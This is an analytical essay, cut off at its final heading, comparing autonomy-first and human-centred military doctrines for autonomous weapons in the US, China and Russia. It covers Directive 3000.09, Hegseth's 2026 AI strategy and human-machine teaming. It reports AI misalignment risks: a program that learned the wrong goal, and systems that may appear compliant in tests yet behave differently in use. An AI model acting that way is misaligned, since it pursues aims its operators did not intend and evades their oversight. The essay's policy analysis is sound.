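# Autonomy-First and Human-Centred Military Doctrine in the Competition between the United States, China and Russia

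## Autonomy in weapons and the two doctrines

An autonomous weapon system can pick out and attack targets on its own once a person has switched it on. Armed forces have had a few for decades, mainly air defences against missiles that arrive faster than a crew can react. Cheap drones and better software now make it practical to give far more weapons this ability, and the United States, China and Russia are all pursuing this. Each must decide how soon to give its units such weapons and how much testing, legal review and human judgement to require first.

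A force with an autonomy-first doctrine fields autonomous systems early and corrects their faults in use, accepting less testing and less human control at the start. A force with a human-centred doctrine organises itself around human judgement and fields autonomous systems only after testing, review and training. All three powers mix the two doctrines, so neither term describes a country as a whole.

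### What makes a weapon autonomous

American officials take their definition of an autonomous weapon from Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. Its two main versions, both titled *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012 and 2023), use the same test. In the 2023 wording, an autonomous weapon is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...".

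The test is what people still have to do, whatever technology the weapon uses. A missile system with 1980s electronics can meet it, while a drone that uses machine learning does not if a soldier chooses every target. The Pentagon calls such a drone semi-autonomous because it attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has chosen. Under the 2023 text, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not. An officer who sends a munition to attack a particular column of tanks has therefore selected the target, while one who sends it into a valley to hit any tank of a certain model has left the selection to the weapon. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the Pentagon group that drafted the original directive, considers this the most significant clarification in the revised version.

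Three weapons show how much room the test leaves for interpretation. The first is Patriot, the US Army's air-defence missile system, in service since the 1980s. In automatic mode it detects an incoming missile and fires at it while the crew watches, ready to intervene. The crew can also run it in modes with less autonomy, so the same launcher's classification can change within a day. *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive*, an essay from the Lieber Institute at West Point, makes the same point about a gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds. It could count as semi-autonomous, human-supervised or autonomous, depending on how soldiers use it.

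The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. Gregory Allen describes it in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In autonomous mode, the Harpy stays over a region for up to nine hours, compares the radio emissions it picks up with a library of enemy radars, and attacks the source of a match without anyone approving the attack. The weapon is decades old, and its maker openly calls it autonomous.

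A pilot can fly a drone over a video link and mark a vehicle, and software then steers the last stretch even if jamming cuts the link. A drone with this automatic terminal guidance is semi-autonomous because a person picked the vehicle. Homing missiles have worked on that principle for over 70 years. CNAS (2015), another Washington think tank, explained that their seekers have a narrow field of view and the missiles have little ability to loiter and search, so the person who launches one still controls what it destroys. If a programmer lets the drone look for another vehicle when the marked one drives off, the drone meets the test for autonomy, though nothing visible about it has changed. The 2012 directive covered a similar case, stating that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform could not attack targets that no operator had selected if it lost communications. The 2023 text has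 no such sentence, but it requires senior review of weapons with an autonomous mode unless another exemption covers them.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who have both worked on the subject at the Pentagon, conclude from cases like these that autonomy is a spectrum. In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in October 2026, they propose asking how autonomous a weapon is rather than whether it is autonomous. That seems right, and the examples suggest measuring how long the weapon runs without instructions, over how large an area, and against what targets. A crewed Patriot battery guarding a base and a Harpy flying alone over enemy territory for nine hours both meet the Pentagon's test, but they have little else in common.

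The meaning of "select", the key verb in the test, is also unsettled. Sari (2026) points out that no authoritative account exists of what selecting a target involves. In 2012 the Pentagon defined it as the *determination* that a target is to be engaged, but in 2023 it changed this to the *identification* of a target for engagement.

Much of the public debate uses a simpler scheme, which the Lieber Institute essay traces to a 2013 publication by Human Rights Watch. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself, but a person can watch and stop it. With a human out of the loop, no person is involved once the system is running. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these to semi-autonomous, supervised and autonomous weapons. The match is loose because the directive also counts supervised weapons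 as autonomous, so Patriot in automatic mode is both autonomous and "on the loop". Having a human "in the loop" also does not guarantee that anyone can call off an attack. A fire-and-forget missile is semi-autonomous because a person chose its target, but that person may have no control over it after launch.

### Where in an operation the software sits

Treating every military use of AI as a weapon causes much confusion. Horowitz and Kahn divide the use of force into three stages. First, leaders decide to start an operation. During the operation, commanders and their staffs work out what to strike, a process called targeting. Operators then use particular weapons against those targets.

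Decision-support systems are part of the targeting process, where they sort data and propose targets or actions to people, who decide. US Central Command has used one such system, the Maven Smart System, during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026. According to Horowitz and Kahn, this kind of software is not a weapon system, even when it helps find a target for an operator with a highly autonomous weapon.

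The directive covers only weapon systems. A munition that picks out a single radar may therefore need the approval of three senior officials, while a program that proposes hundreds of targets to a headquarters does not need their approval under this policy. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, sets out three options for governments: bring decision-support systems into the existing talks on autonomous weapons, open a separate process for them, or take no special approach.

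Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande would draw the boundary elsewhere. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), they distinguish autonomy on the platform from autonomy in what they call the orchestration layer. Autonomy on the platform is what a single drone can do when it loses contact with its pilot, such as navigate without GPS or find and strike a target. The orchestration layer is software that combines feeds from many sensors, maintains a common picture of the battlefield, keeps aircraft out of each other's way and assigns tasks, potentially to thousands of machines at once. Their main example is Ukraine's Delta. Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone, which Bondar and Mande argue nobody could manage without a common layer.

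An orchestration layer that only proposes targets is a decision-support system. If it instead passes a target straight to a drone without human confirmation, the layer and the drone together meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. Bondar and Mande want the definition to say so, and to cover any software agent that can select and engage targets, whether or not it is inside a munition. The international wording may already be that broad. The text from the chair of the UN expert group on these weapons, as quoted by Sari, refers to a combination of weapons and "functionally integrated technological components". Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers updating the Pentagon's definitions to rewriting them.

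Even specialists use the terms for autonomy inconsistently. Bondar and Mande write that no one has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a platform, but later in the same paper they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The Harpy met the Pentagon's test for autonomy decades ago. When an official or a company announces "full autonomy", it is useful to find out which tasks a person no longer performs.

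### The two doctrines and the two kinds of speed

The doctrines differ most clearly in their requirements for fielding a weapon. An autonomy-first force wants evidence that the weapon is useful and tolerably safe for nearby troops, and accepts known gaps. A human-centred force wants realistic trials against an enemy who fights back, a legal review, and operators who understand how the weapon fails.

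The two doctrines also differ on who may stop an attack. In a purely human-centred force, a person can refuse each attack and has enough time and information to decide. An autonomy-first force keeps a supervisor where the radio link allows it, and elsewhere relies on limits that people set in advance, such as an area, a time and a type of target. A human-centred force uses trials and exercises to look for faults, while an autonomy-first force expects to find many in combat, where each engagement yields data for the next software update.

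Most actual proposals mix the two doctrines. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asks Congress to require at least five seconds of human decision time before an autonomous lethal attack, arguing that an operator with less time becomes a rubber stamp. This rule is plainly human-centred, but ARI would let commanders waive it and would exempt time-critical defences, which would allow machine speed in the kind of defence Patriot provides. Bondar and Mande argue from the autonomy-first side, warning that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" and that Russia learns from every engagement. But they want the United States to start experimenting in its own training and exercises and to evaluate systematically how the software fails, which is a largely human-centred way of finding faults.

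"Speed" has two meanings in this debate, and a force can be quick in one sense but slow in the other. Fielding speed, measured in months or years, is how quickly a force gets a new system into its units and learns to use it. Decision speed, measured in minutes or seconds, is how quickly it goes from detecting a target to acting on it.

In autumn 2026, the American military faced complaints that it fielded weapons too slowly and concerns that its decisions might become too fast. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to address an acquisition system that was not keeping pace with technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). In November, he reissued guidance to speed up the purchase and fielding of counter-drone weapons, whose approval Vincent describes as "historically lengthy" (2026, *Hegseth issues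 ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). At a Washington hearing in September, critics warned that targeting with AI may outrun people's ability to check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Ukraine has shown something like the reverse. Delta began in 2016 as a digital map drawn by volunteers and grew one application at a time as units asked for more. Bondar and Mande find that a typical drone strike still takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack. The case for buying faster therefore doesn't justify making attack decisions faster, and a rule such as ARI's five seconds would not delay drone deliveries.

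### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive's main requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase is in both versions, and the United States has based its position at the UN on it. "Appropriate" is deliberately flexible because, according to a 2018 government paper quoted in the Congressional Research Service's primer, no fixed level of judgement suits every weapon and situation. This judgement covers how, when, where and why to use a weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously.

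Developers must then test the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, to show that it works as expected and finishes its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or seek further input from an operator. The 2023 text adds that minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission.

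Some autonomous weapons also need a senior review before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. The number of things they must verify grew from eleven in 2012 to fourteen in 2023.

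The directive would treat the three example weapons differently. Patriot guarding a base from a missile attack is exempt from the review, as are other supervised weapons that defend staffed installations against fast or massed attacks, provided they target objects and not people. The drone with terminal guidance is exempt as long as it has no autonomous mode. A Harpy in American service would need both approvals if used offensively to hunt radars. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in an urgent case.

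The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. Horowitz, then the official responsible for it, told reporters in 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) complains that Pentagon officials and world leaders still cite a human-in-the-loop requirement that does not exist.

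He also called the 2023 revision "not a major policy change". Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the policy inadequate, agreed that the change was not radical. Some of the revisions tightened the policy and others loosened it. The directive now limits the area in which a weapon operates as well as the time, and the services must monitor fielded systems for changes that require new tests. But Scharre notes that testing need only "provide sufficient confidence" in good performance, where it once had to "ensure" it, and that supervised weapons may now defend a base or an uncrewed ship with nobody beside them to shut them down. Waivers are also easier to request, since any one of the reviewing officials can now ask for one, where previously all of them had to. The waiver clause no longer excludes the legal review, although another paragraph still requires the services to carry out such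 reviews. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered a further update.

It is hard to tell how much the review has slowed anyone down. A Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), and Allen wrote in 2022 that no Pentagon organisation had tried. In August 2023 an official finally told DefenseScoop that the process had started, but did not name a weapon. The review therefore blocked no weapon for most of its first decade, because none was submitted. It may have discouraged people from submitting any, and so may misreadings of the policy. In 2021 the colonel in charge of requirements at the Pentagon's counter-drone office said that policy obliged him to keep a human in the decision to fire. Allen points out that the directive allowed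 the kind of defensive autonomy the colonel thought forbidden, and expressly exempted it from senior review.

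## The case for fielding autonomous weapons quickly

The fullest official case for speed is the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense. Defense Secretary Hegseth set it out in a six-page memorandum to the Pentagon's leaders and commanders on 9 January 2026. He describes military AI as a race "for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins", and judges that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

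Commercial AI models improve so quickly that a force with last year's model is behind. Hegseth therefore cares less about which systems a unit owns than about how soon it gets the next version. He wants the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release. He also wants small teams to compete to build tools, hand them to operators, collect feedback "within days not years" and send out updates faster than an enemy can adapt. Officials must report every month how quickly each lead project gets its systems into use.

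Hegseth calls whatever slows this cycle a "blocker", and his list includes test and evaluation, contracting, hiring and data sharing. A new board can waive any requirement not in statute, and he wants officials to judge such trade-offs "as if we were at war". DefenseScoop's *‘Accelerate like hell’* (2026) reports that, in a speech three days later, he complained that the United States was running a "peacetime science fair" while its potential adversaries ran a "wartime arms race". He added that barriers such as testing were now "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences" (Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, gives the official account). His reasoning is that slow testing can lead to deaths, as faulty weapons can.

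A legal commentary, *Governance as a “Blocker”*, objects that the strategy assumes more oversight must mean less speed. It adds that the Pentagon is losing the acquisition staff who would have to judge the waivers. Some testing also saves time, because engineers who find a fault before production do not have to fix it in thousands of delivered weapons.

The strategy covers all military AI. Its seven lead projects range from chatbots for the department's three million staff to Swarm Forge, which pairs elite combat units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting. The public text never mentions Directive 3000.09. Hegseth's sentence about risk does not distinguish between a program that drafts emails, where an error hardly matters, and one that picks targets, where an error could be fatal.

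### What "imperfect alignment" could mean

Hegseth does not define alignment. AI researchers use the word for whether a system pursues the aim its makers intended, and CNAS reads his sentence that way in *Off Target* (2026). It gives the example of a program that researchers trained to reach a coin at the end of an obstacle course. The coin was always at the right-hand end, so the program learned to go right, and nothing in its training revealed the error. When the researchers moved the coin, the program still went right. Making a system more capable does not fix this kind of fault, because a targeting system that has learned the wrong target will get better at finding that target.

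The word can also mean ordinary agreement. Hegseth uses "aligned" and "aligns" elsewhere in the memorandum, both times for agreement between policies. If he meant the same here, he was telling his staff not to wait until every office and plan agreed, an instruction few people would dispute.

A political reading of imperfect alignment is less plausible, because Hegseth treats imperfect alignment as a risk worth taking but forbids ideological "tuning" outright. That ban appears in a separate passage, which also demands contracts that permit "any lawful use". Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complained that the related demand for "model objectivity" mixes technical needs with political positioning (R Street Institute's *Tech leader*).

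The technical reading fits best, because the sentence weighs one risk of deployment against another. The Navy seems to read it that way too. Its AI strategy repeats the sentence almost word for word, according to GovCIO Media's *Navy CTO*. The strategy took effect in July 2026, according to the U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026). Tomer Atzili, who leads the Navy department's work on frontier AI, wants models continuously tested for misalignment, MeriTalk reports. On this reading, Hegseth accepts that some systems will pursue the wrong aim and expects their users to notice in time. He doesn't estimate either risk.

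### Why waiting might cost more

Most drones still depend on a continuous link to a human operator, which Bondar and Mande of CSIS call a tether. Jamming, hills, distance and the curvature of the Earth can all cut the link. David Petraeus, the retired general who commanded American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan, and Isaac Flanagan write in *The Autonomous Battlefield* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026) that Ukrainian crews now launch drones expecting to lose the link within minutes. Success therefore depends on what the crews programmed beforehand.

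Jamming is a stronger argument for software that can finish an attack than for software that chooses the target. If the link fails after a pilot has marked a vehicle, terminal guidance is enough to finish the attack. A force needs full autonomy only when the link fails before anyone has picked a target, or when no link can reach the target area. Good crews can also keep their links. In a December 2024 assault near Kharkiv that Petraeus and Flanagan describe, a Ukrainian brigade attacked with remotely controlled machines and lost none to jamming.

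Even with perfect links, armed forces would run short of people. Bondar and Mande give a range of three to six people per strike, so attacking with 1,000 drones at once would take 3,000 to 6,000 people. The Pentagon plans to field more than 300,000 drones. Bondar and Mande conclude that software is the only solution, and it is hard to disagree given these numbers. But most of the people in such a crew fly the drone, watch the sensors or prepare the payload. Software could take over much of that work and leave the decision to attack with the commander.

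The argument from decision speed applies to the commander as well. Petraeus and Flanagan write that "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose". Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, professors at the U.S. Army War College, explain why in their 2024 essay *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*. The title refers to a television comedy in which two women wrapping chocolates on an ever-faster conveyor belt start hiding the ones they miss in their clothes. Hill and Gerras expect overloaded officers to improvise in much the same way, by approving recommendations in bundles, accepting whatever the software proposes, or changing its settings without permission so that fewer decisions reach them. In each case the machine would make the decision, while everyone would still claim that a human was in the loop.

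Hill and Gerras cite an Israeli officer who used Lavender, a program that reportedly selected bombing targets in Gaza. The officer spent 20 seconds on each target and felt he had "zero added value as a human". His account is good evidence that human approval can become a formality, but it does little to show that combat makes this unavoidable. The backlog of targets came from the program's output, and commanders could have slowed the program down or given the officers more time. Hill and Gerras cite no trial in which an autonomous force beat a supervised one. Even if they are right about decision speed, a weapon that must act without approval arguably needs more testing before it is fielded, because nobody will be there to catch its mistakes.

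One argument for fielding autonomous weapons early is that a force then goes through more rounds of correction and finds faults that no study would have predicted. According to Petraeus and Flanagan, Ukraine updates its drone software every two weeks, while NATO takes 15 to 20 months to revise its doctrine. The Navy's strategy, quoted by GovCIO Media, predicts that in a long conflict "the force that learns and adapts faster will dominate its enemy". Maggie Smith and Teddy MacDonald, two Army captains writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, compare the choice of when to field these weapons to the one facing makers of self-driving cars. Some companies hold their software back until they consider it safe, while Tesla released its software early and relied on data from its customers' driving to improve it.

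Tesla can learn from use because its cars drive every day, on roads that nobody is altering to deceive them, and send their data back. A weapon may go years without being fired, and then face an enemy who is trying to fool it. If jamming cuts a munition's link and it flies on, it cannot report what it attacked, so its designers may learn least from the missions on which it was most autonomous. A misaligned system may also make no errors for its users to correct until conditions change, as with the program that always went right.

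Bondar and Mande favour experimenting in training and exercises, which is a partial answer. Exercises allow repetition and a complete record of what each machine did, but they lack an enemy with a real stake in defeating the machines.

Delay also causes casualties. When an American F-15E went down over Iran in April 2026, 155 aircraft and hundreds of people took part in the operation to rescue its two-person crew. Bondar and Mande use the episode to argue for sending machines where people now go. The Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice* cites Kathleen Hicks, who as deputy defense secretary in 2023 praised cheap autonomous systems that "put fewer people in the line of fire". The retired Air Force general David Deptula warns in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that most proposed restrictions on these weapons would probably put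 more lives at risk. The F-15E episode supports the case for uncrewed aircraft of any kind, since a remotely piloted one would not have needed a rescue either, and autonomy saves further lives only where remote control fails.

This argument does explain why institutions may be too cautious. Investigators can count the people a faulty weapon kills, but they cannot identify the soldiers who would have lived if a weapon had arrived sooner. Atzili told an audience that the Navy department has traditionally concentrated on the "risk of action" and paid less attention to the "risk of inaction". Smith and MacDonald argue that "short-term risk aversion is really long-term risk seeking". But an advocate can claim that a weapon that does not yet exist would save almost any number of lives.

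Finally, a rival may field autonomous weapons first. *Beyond Belief* (Hill and Gerras, 2024) gives three reasons to expect Russia and China to press ahead: their working-age populations are shrinking, their rulers have cause to fear their own soldiers, and both countries worry about falling behind the United States. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model* cites a 2026 American threat assessment that describes a Chinese national strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030. In a debate summarised in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, the side arguing for speed regarded technological inferiority as the most dangerous risk and moving first as the best deterrent. These motives and plans make it likely that rivals will build autonomous weapons, but they do not show that the weapons will work or that fielding them second would be a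 serious disadvantage.

### What advocates of speed would hand over to machines

Petraeus and Flanagan want the United States to prepare for autonomous formations. These are groups of air, ground and naval machines, as large as a platoon or a battalion, that coordinate with one another and carry out a commander's plan even when out of contact. The machines would choose among authorised actions from launch. By their count, only thousands of drones today can find and strike a target without continuous control, while people fly millions remotely.

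A commander of such a formation would spend less time directing the battle and more time writing its rules beforehand. These rules would set boundaries, time limits, permitted targets, prohibited actions and the conditions for breaking off. In the paper's example, machines may strike enemy armoured vehicles moving along a defined corridor, but need human confirmation for any target within 500 metres of a hospital or school. If jamming has cut the link, a machine following this rule must hold its fire within that distance. People would still decide when to escalate, how to deal with the population, and whether a strike serves the political aim. The paper concedes that two autonomous forces could still drive each other into an exchange that no commander intended.

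The hardest part of their scheme is telling the software what to do in situations the commander did not foresee. They compare this to delegating to a trusted subordinate, but a subordinate can work out what the commander would have wanted. Only extensive trials could show whether a machine would do anything similar.

Petraeus and Flanagan also differ from Hegseth about haste, because they think doctrine is what needs to move faster. They argue that the side that works out how to use autonomous formations will win, even with a smaller fleet, and that American forces must develop sound concepts *before* fielding the machines at scale. Revising the Pentagon's core doctrine normally takes at least 15 months, so they would let regional commanders issue provisional guidance and put doctrine writers alongside the units that test doctrine. When the administration asked for $54.6 billion for autonomous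 warfare, they warned that buying hardware without doctrine leads to waste (Small Wars Journal's *Petraeus* (2026)). Petraeus has since praised the new Autonomous Warfare Command but still thinks change is too slow (Livingstone (2026), *US military needs ‘urgent revolutionary institutional change’ to prepare for modern war*).

Hill and Gerras would hand over much more to machines. They want the United States to lead in "empowered military AI", meaning AI that makes lethal and other high-stakes decisions by itself amid great uncertainty. They begin their case in War Room's *Meat Versus Machines* by attacking the belief that human intuition will always be superior. They rely on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who held that people acquire sound intuition only in a predictable setting, with repeated practice and prompt, clear feedback. War rarely offers any of these, and officers are less likely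 than machines to survive their mistakes and learn from them.

This is a fair challenge to anyone who treats human judgement as beyond question, but a machine that learns from combat also gets unclear feedback, and it can repeat an error across thousands of copies before anyone notices. Hill and Gerras seem aware of this difficulty, because they require the AI to outperform human experts in simulations of complex battles, or to "be better than the best". They would accept failure only after a very long effort, probably decades, costing hundreds of billions of dollars or more. They also call for arms control alongside development, so that such systems do not spread without safety controls. They are therefore arguing for building and testing these systems with conviction, not for issuing them to units with known faults. Unlike Hegseth, neither they nor Petraeus and Flanagan list testing among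 the things to remove.

### Weighing delay against faults

Hegseth's claim that one risk outweighs the other depends on how large each risk is. Suppose, for illustration, that a force could field an autonomous weapon now or first spend three years removing its faults, and that the chance of war is 3% each year. The chance of three years without war is 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97, or about 91.3%, so if the force waits, there is about an 8.7% chance that war starts before the weapon is fielded.

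*L* is the extra loss the force would suffer if war came and it did not have the weapon. *F* is the added loss from fielding early, through accidents and mistaken attacks that three more years of work would have prevented. The force bears *F* whether or not war comes, but it bears *L* only if war does. With a 0.087 chance of war, the expected loss is 0.087 × *L* from waiting and *F* from fielding early. Fielding early therefore reduces expected losses only if *L* is more than about 11.5 times *F*. If the early faults would kill 20 people, for instance, lacking the weapon in a war would have to result in more than about 230 extra deaths to justify fielding it early.

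The table gives the same multiple for other assumptions.

| Chance of war each year | One-year delay | Three-year delay | Five-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 34 | 20 |
| 3% | 33 | 11.5 | 7.1 |
| 10% | 10 | 3.7 | 2.4 |

Delaying a weapon as a precaution becomes harder to justify as the delay lengthens and the threat of war grows. Hegseth's instruction to judge risks as if the country were at war amounts to setting the chance of war at 100%. The multiple then falls to one, and early fielding is worthwhile whenever the weapon does more good than harm. Whether the instruction is sensible depends on how likely war is, which nobody can measure with confidence.

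The timing of a weapon's faults matters as much as their severity. A cheap attack drone that sits in a warehouse until war breaks out can do little damage in peacetime. If its faults matter only in war, the chance of war scales the benefits and harms of early fielding equally and doesn't affect which is greater, so even a mediocre drone is worth having early. But an armed vessel that patrols near a rival's fleet every day could make its first serious error in peacetime and start the war it was meant to deter. The case for speed is therefore much stronger for the drone. Exercises like those Bondar and Mande propose would help with both by exposing faults without delaying fielding.

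The calculation also assumes that the early weapon works. If it has only an even chance of working, the expected benefit halves and the multiple doubles to about 23. The multiple would also double if a rival quickly fielded a countermeasure that cancelled half the benefit.

It also assumes that fielding early does not make war more likely. If early fielding alarmed the rival enough to raise the yearly chance of war from 3% to 4%, the chance of war within three years would rise from 8.7% to about 11.5%. Even a faultless weapon would then be worth fielding early only if fighting without it increased the losses from a war by about a third.

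## The case for keeping human judgement at the centre

Defenders of a human-centred doctrine make both military and moral arguments. They expect a force with good commanders and well-tested weapons to beat one that fielded its machines sooner, because war keeps producing situations that nobody prepared the machines for. They also hold that the law of war gives people duties that no machine can take over. Progress in AI threatens the military argument much more than the legal one.

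### Cheap prediction and scarce judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue in *Prediction and Judgment*, an article in *International Security*, that people matter more as an army relies more on AI. They had set out the reasoning in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), an essay for the Brookings Institution, where they divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether the shape under a camouflage net is a missile launcher. Judgement means deciding what each possible outcome is worth.

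Machine learning has made predictions easier to produce, and this increases demand for the human judgement used with them, just as cheaper bread increases demand for butter. A headquarters that receives a thousand predictions a day needs people to decide what to do about them.

An invented example shows why better prediction cannot replace judgement. Suppose software estimates an 85% chance that a truck is carrying rockets, and a commander must decide whether to strike it. If she thinks destroying a civilian truck is four times as bad as letting a rocket truck escape, she should strike whenever the chance is above 80%. If she thinks it is nine times as bad, she needs more than 90% and should not strike. The prediction is the same in both cases, but the right decision depends on how much weight she gives to civilian lives, which no sensor can determine for her.

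Sometimes a commander can fix these weights in advance, and a machine can then apply them repeatedly. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect automation to work best where this is possible and data are plentiful.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Judgement easy to define in advance** | Machines do well (logistics, administration) | Machines are risky (targeting errors) |
| **Judgement difficult** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

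Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that much of war combines poor data with unclear aims. An enemy tries to keep the data poor by hiding, planting false information, and changing his tactics once a machine has learned to recognise the old ones. Aims are often unclear because allies, politicians and officers disagree about what a war is for. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect even junior soldiers to need more political sense, and wars to become longer and less decisive.

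This argument is deduced from economics rather than from evidence of combat, and it leaves open when people should exercise judgement. Petraeus and Flanagan could accept almost all of it, because in their model commanders write the machines' rules before launch. It counts against their autonomous formations only where a commander cannot foresee enough to write good rules. The philosophers Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, think the rules will often be simple, because in some areas every enemy submarine, tank or fighter aircraft may be a legitimate target and existing AI can tell these from civilian objects. That is convincing for submarines in the open ocean, but much less so for trucks near a town.

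### Dividing the work between people and machines

In *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare*, Paul Scharre (2015) argued for combining people and machines, using chess as his model. After losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov founded a form of chess in which players could consult a program. Scharre reported that these teams, known as centaurs, played better than people or programs alone. He expected combined teams to do better in war too, because machines are fast and precise but "brittle", meaning that they fail badly outside the conditions their makers planned for.

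Sparrow and Henschke note that doctrine for the American gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds requires an operator to authorise each engagement, to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Scharre describes a harder case, in which a drone's camera shows a person in a dark alley holding something. With enough training images, software could become better than people at telling a rifle from a rake. But identifying the object would not settle whether the person is an enemy fighter, because civilians in the area may carry rifles to protect themselves from bandits, and a man with a shovel may have just buried a bomb.

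In the U.S. Army War College's *AI* (2023), a podcast discussion with Sparrow, Scharre concedes that chess programs are now so good that the human partner in a centaur team "just gets in the way". Research on other tasks is also discouraging. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reports that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 74 studies and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, reports losses in decision-making tasks and where the AI alone outperformed people, but gains where people alone outperformed the AI.

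Chess is weak evidence about the man in the alley because it has fixed rules, complete information and an undisputed aim. But it was also the original evidence for centaurs, or human-machine teams, so their defenders cannot fairly cite only the years in which it supported their case. It is sensible to give people the parts of a task that they still do better than machines, and armed forces will have to keep checking which parts those are.

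Sparrow and Henschke doubt that people will stay in charge. They expect many teams to be "minotaurs", in which AI directs people as the mythical creature's bull's head directs its human body. Amazon's warehouses already work this way, with software telling workers what to collect and where. AI has advanced faster than robotics, so a staff officer's planning may be easier to automate than a mechanic's manual work. Sparrow and Henschke even see an ethical reason to accept such direction where it would prevent friendly fire and keep soldiers alive.

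A human supervisor also has to be good at the job. An essay in War on the Rocks points out that people learn to handle hard cases by doing easy ones, and organisations automate the easy ones first. Training may help, since *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) found that 236 West Point cadets were better than the general public at judging when to trust an algorithm.

### Whether testing and rules slow a force down

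Hegseth lists testing among the "blockers". In its 2022 strategy for responsible AI, by contrast, the Pentagon called such work a "force multiplier" (Courtney, 2026, *The AI Acquisition Nexus*). The idea is that a force moves faster when its people have good reason to trust their equipment.

Commanders tend to avoid weapons they do not trust. Sparrow used to ask people who predicted that AI would outperform humans whether they would build their next submarines with no room for a crew, and few said they would. Distrust can also lead to deaths. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that, according to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified as civilian. The case supports the argument about trust, but it also counts against the assumption that a human check makes an attack safer.

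Testing can also expose a fault before an enemy exploits it. Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, wants testers to attack AI systems as an enemy would, for instance by tampering with a model or giving it hostile instructions. In its guidance, the Pentagon already tells testers to use data that the contractor did not train on, so that a system cannot pass because it has already seen the test data. The results go into an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is trustworthy enough for a specific range of conditions. A commander can use it to see where the weapon works and where to keep it switched off.

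No test covers everything. Scharre warns that however well a system performs beforehand, nobody knows what an enemy will do. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* adds that AI systems may appear compliant in tests but behave differently in use. Advocates of speed can cite both points to argue that faults should be found through use.

They have a better reply in how the Pentagon approves software. Courtney finds that clearing a program for a military network routinely takes three to six months, while Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days. The services also repeat each other's work. If the Navy wanted to adapt an Air Force program that predicts engine failures, its testers would not have to look at the Air Force's evidence. This repetition takes time and adds little safety. Courtney proposes a common standard of evidence, which would remove much of the delay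 while keeping the tests.

Rules may also matter to allies and suppliers. *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Morgan, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2020), a RAND study for the US Air Force, counts alliances among America's main advantages and urges the United States to align its policies on military AI with its partners'. An ally that considers certain attacks unlawful has reason to withhold data that would help carry them out. Companies can also withhold their work, as Google did when it left Project Maven, the Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage.

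*Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes the rival expectation that the country leading in AI will shape the standards others adopt. On that view, allies will adapt to American practice. Hegseth responds to reluctant companies by demanding contracts that permit any lawful use, which works as long as enough good suppliers will sign.

### Duties that the law gives to people

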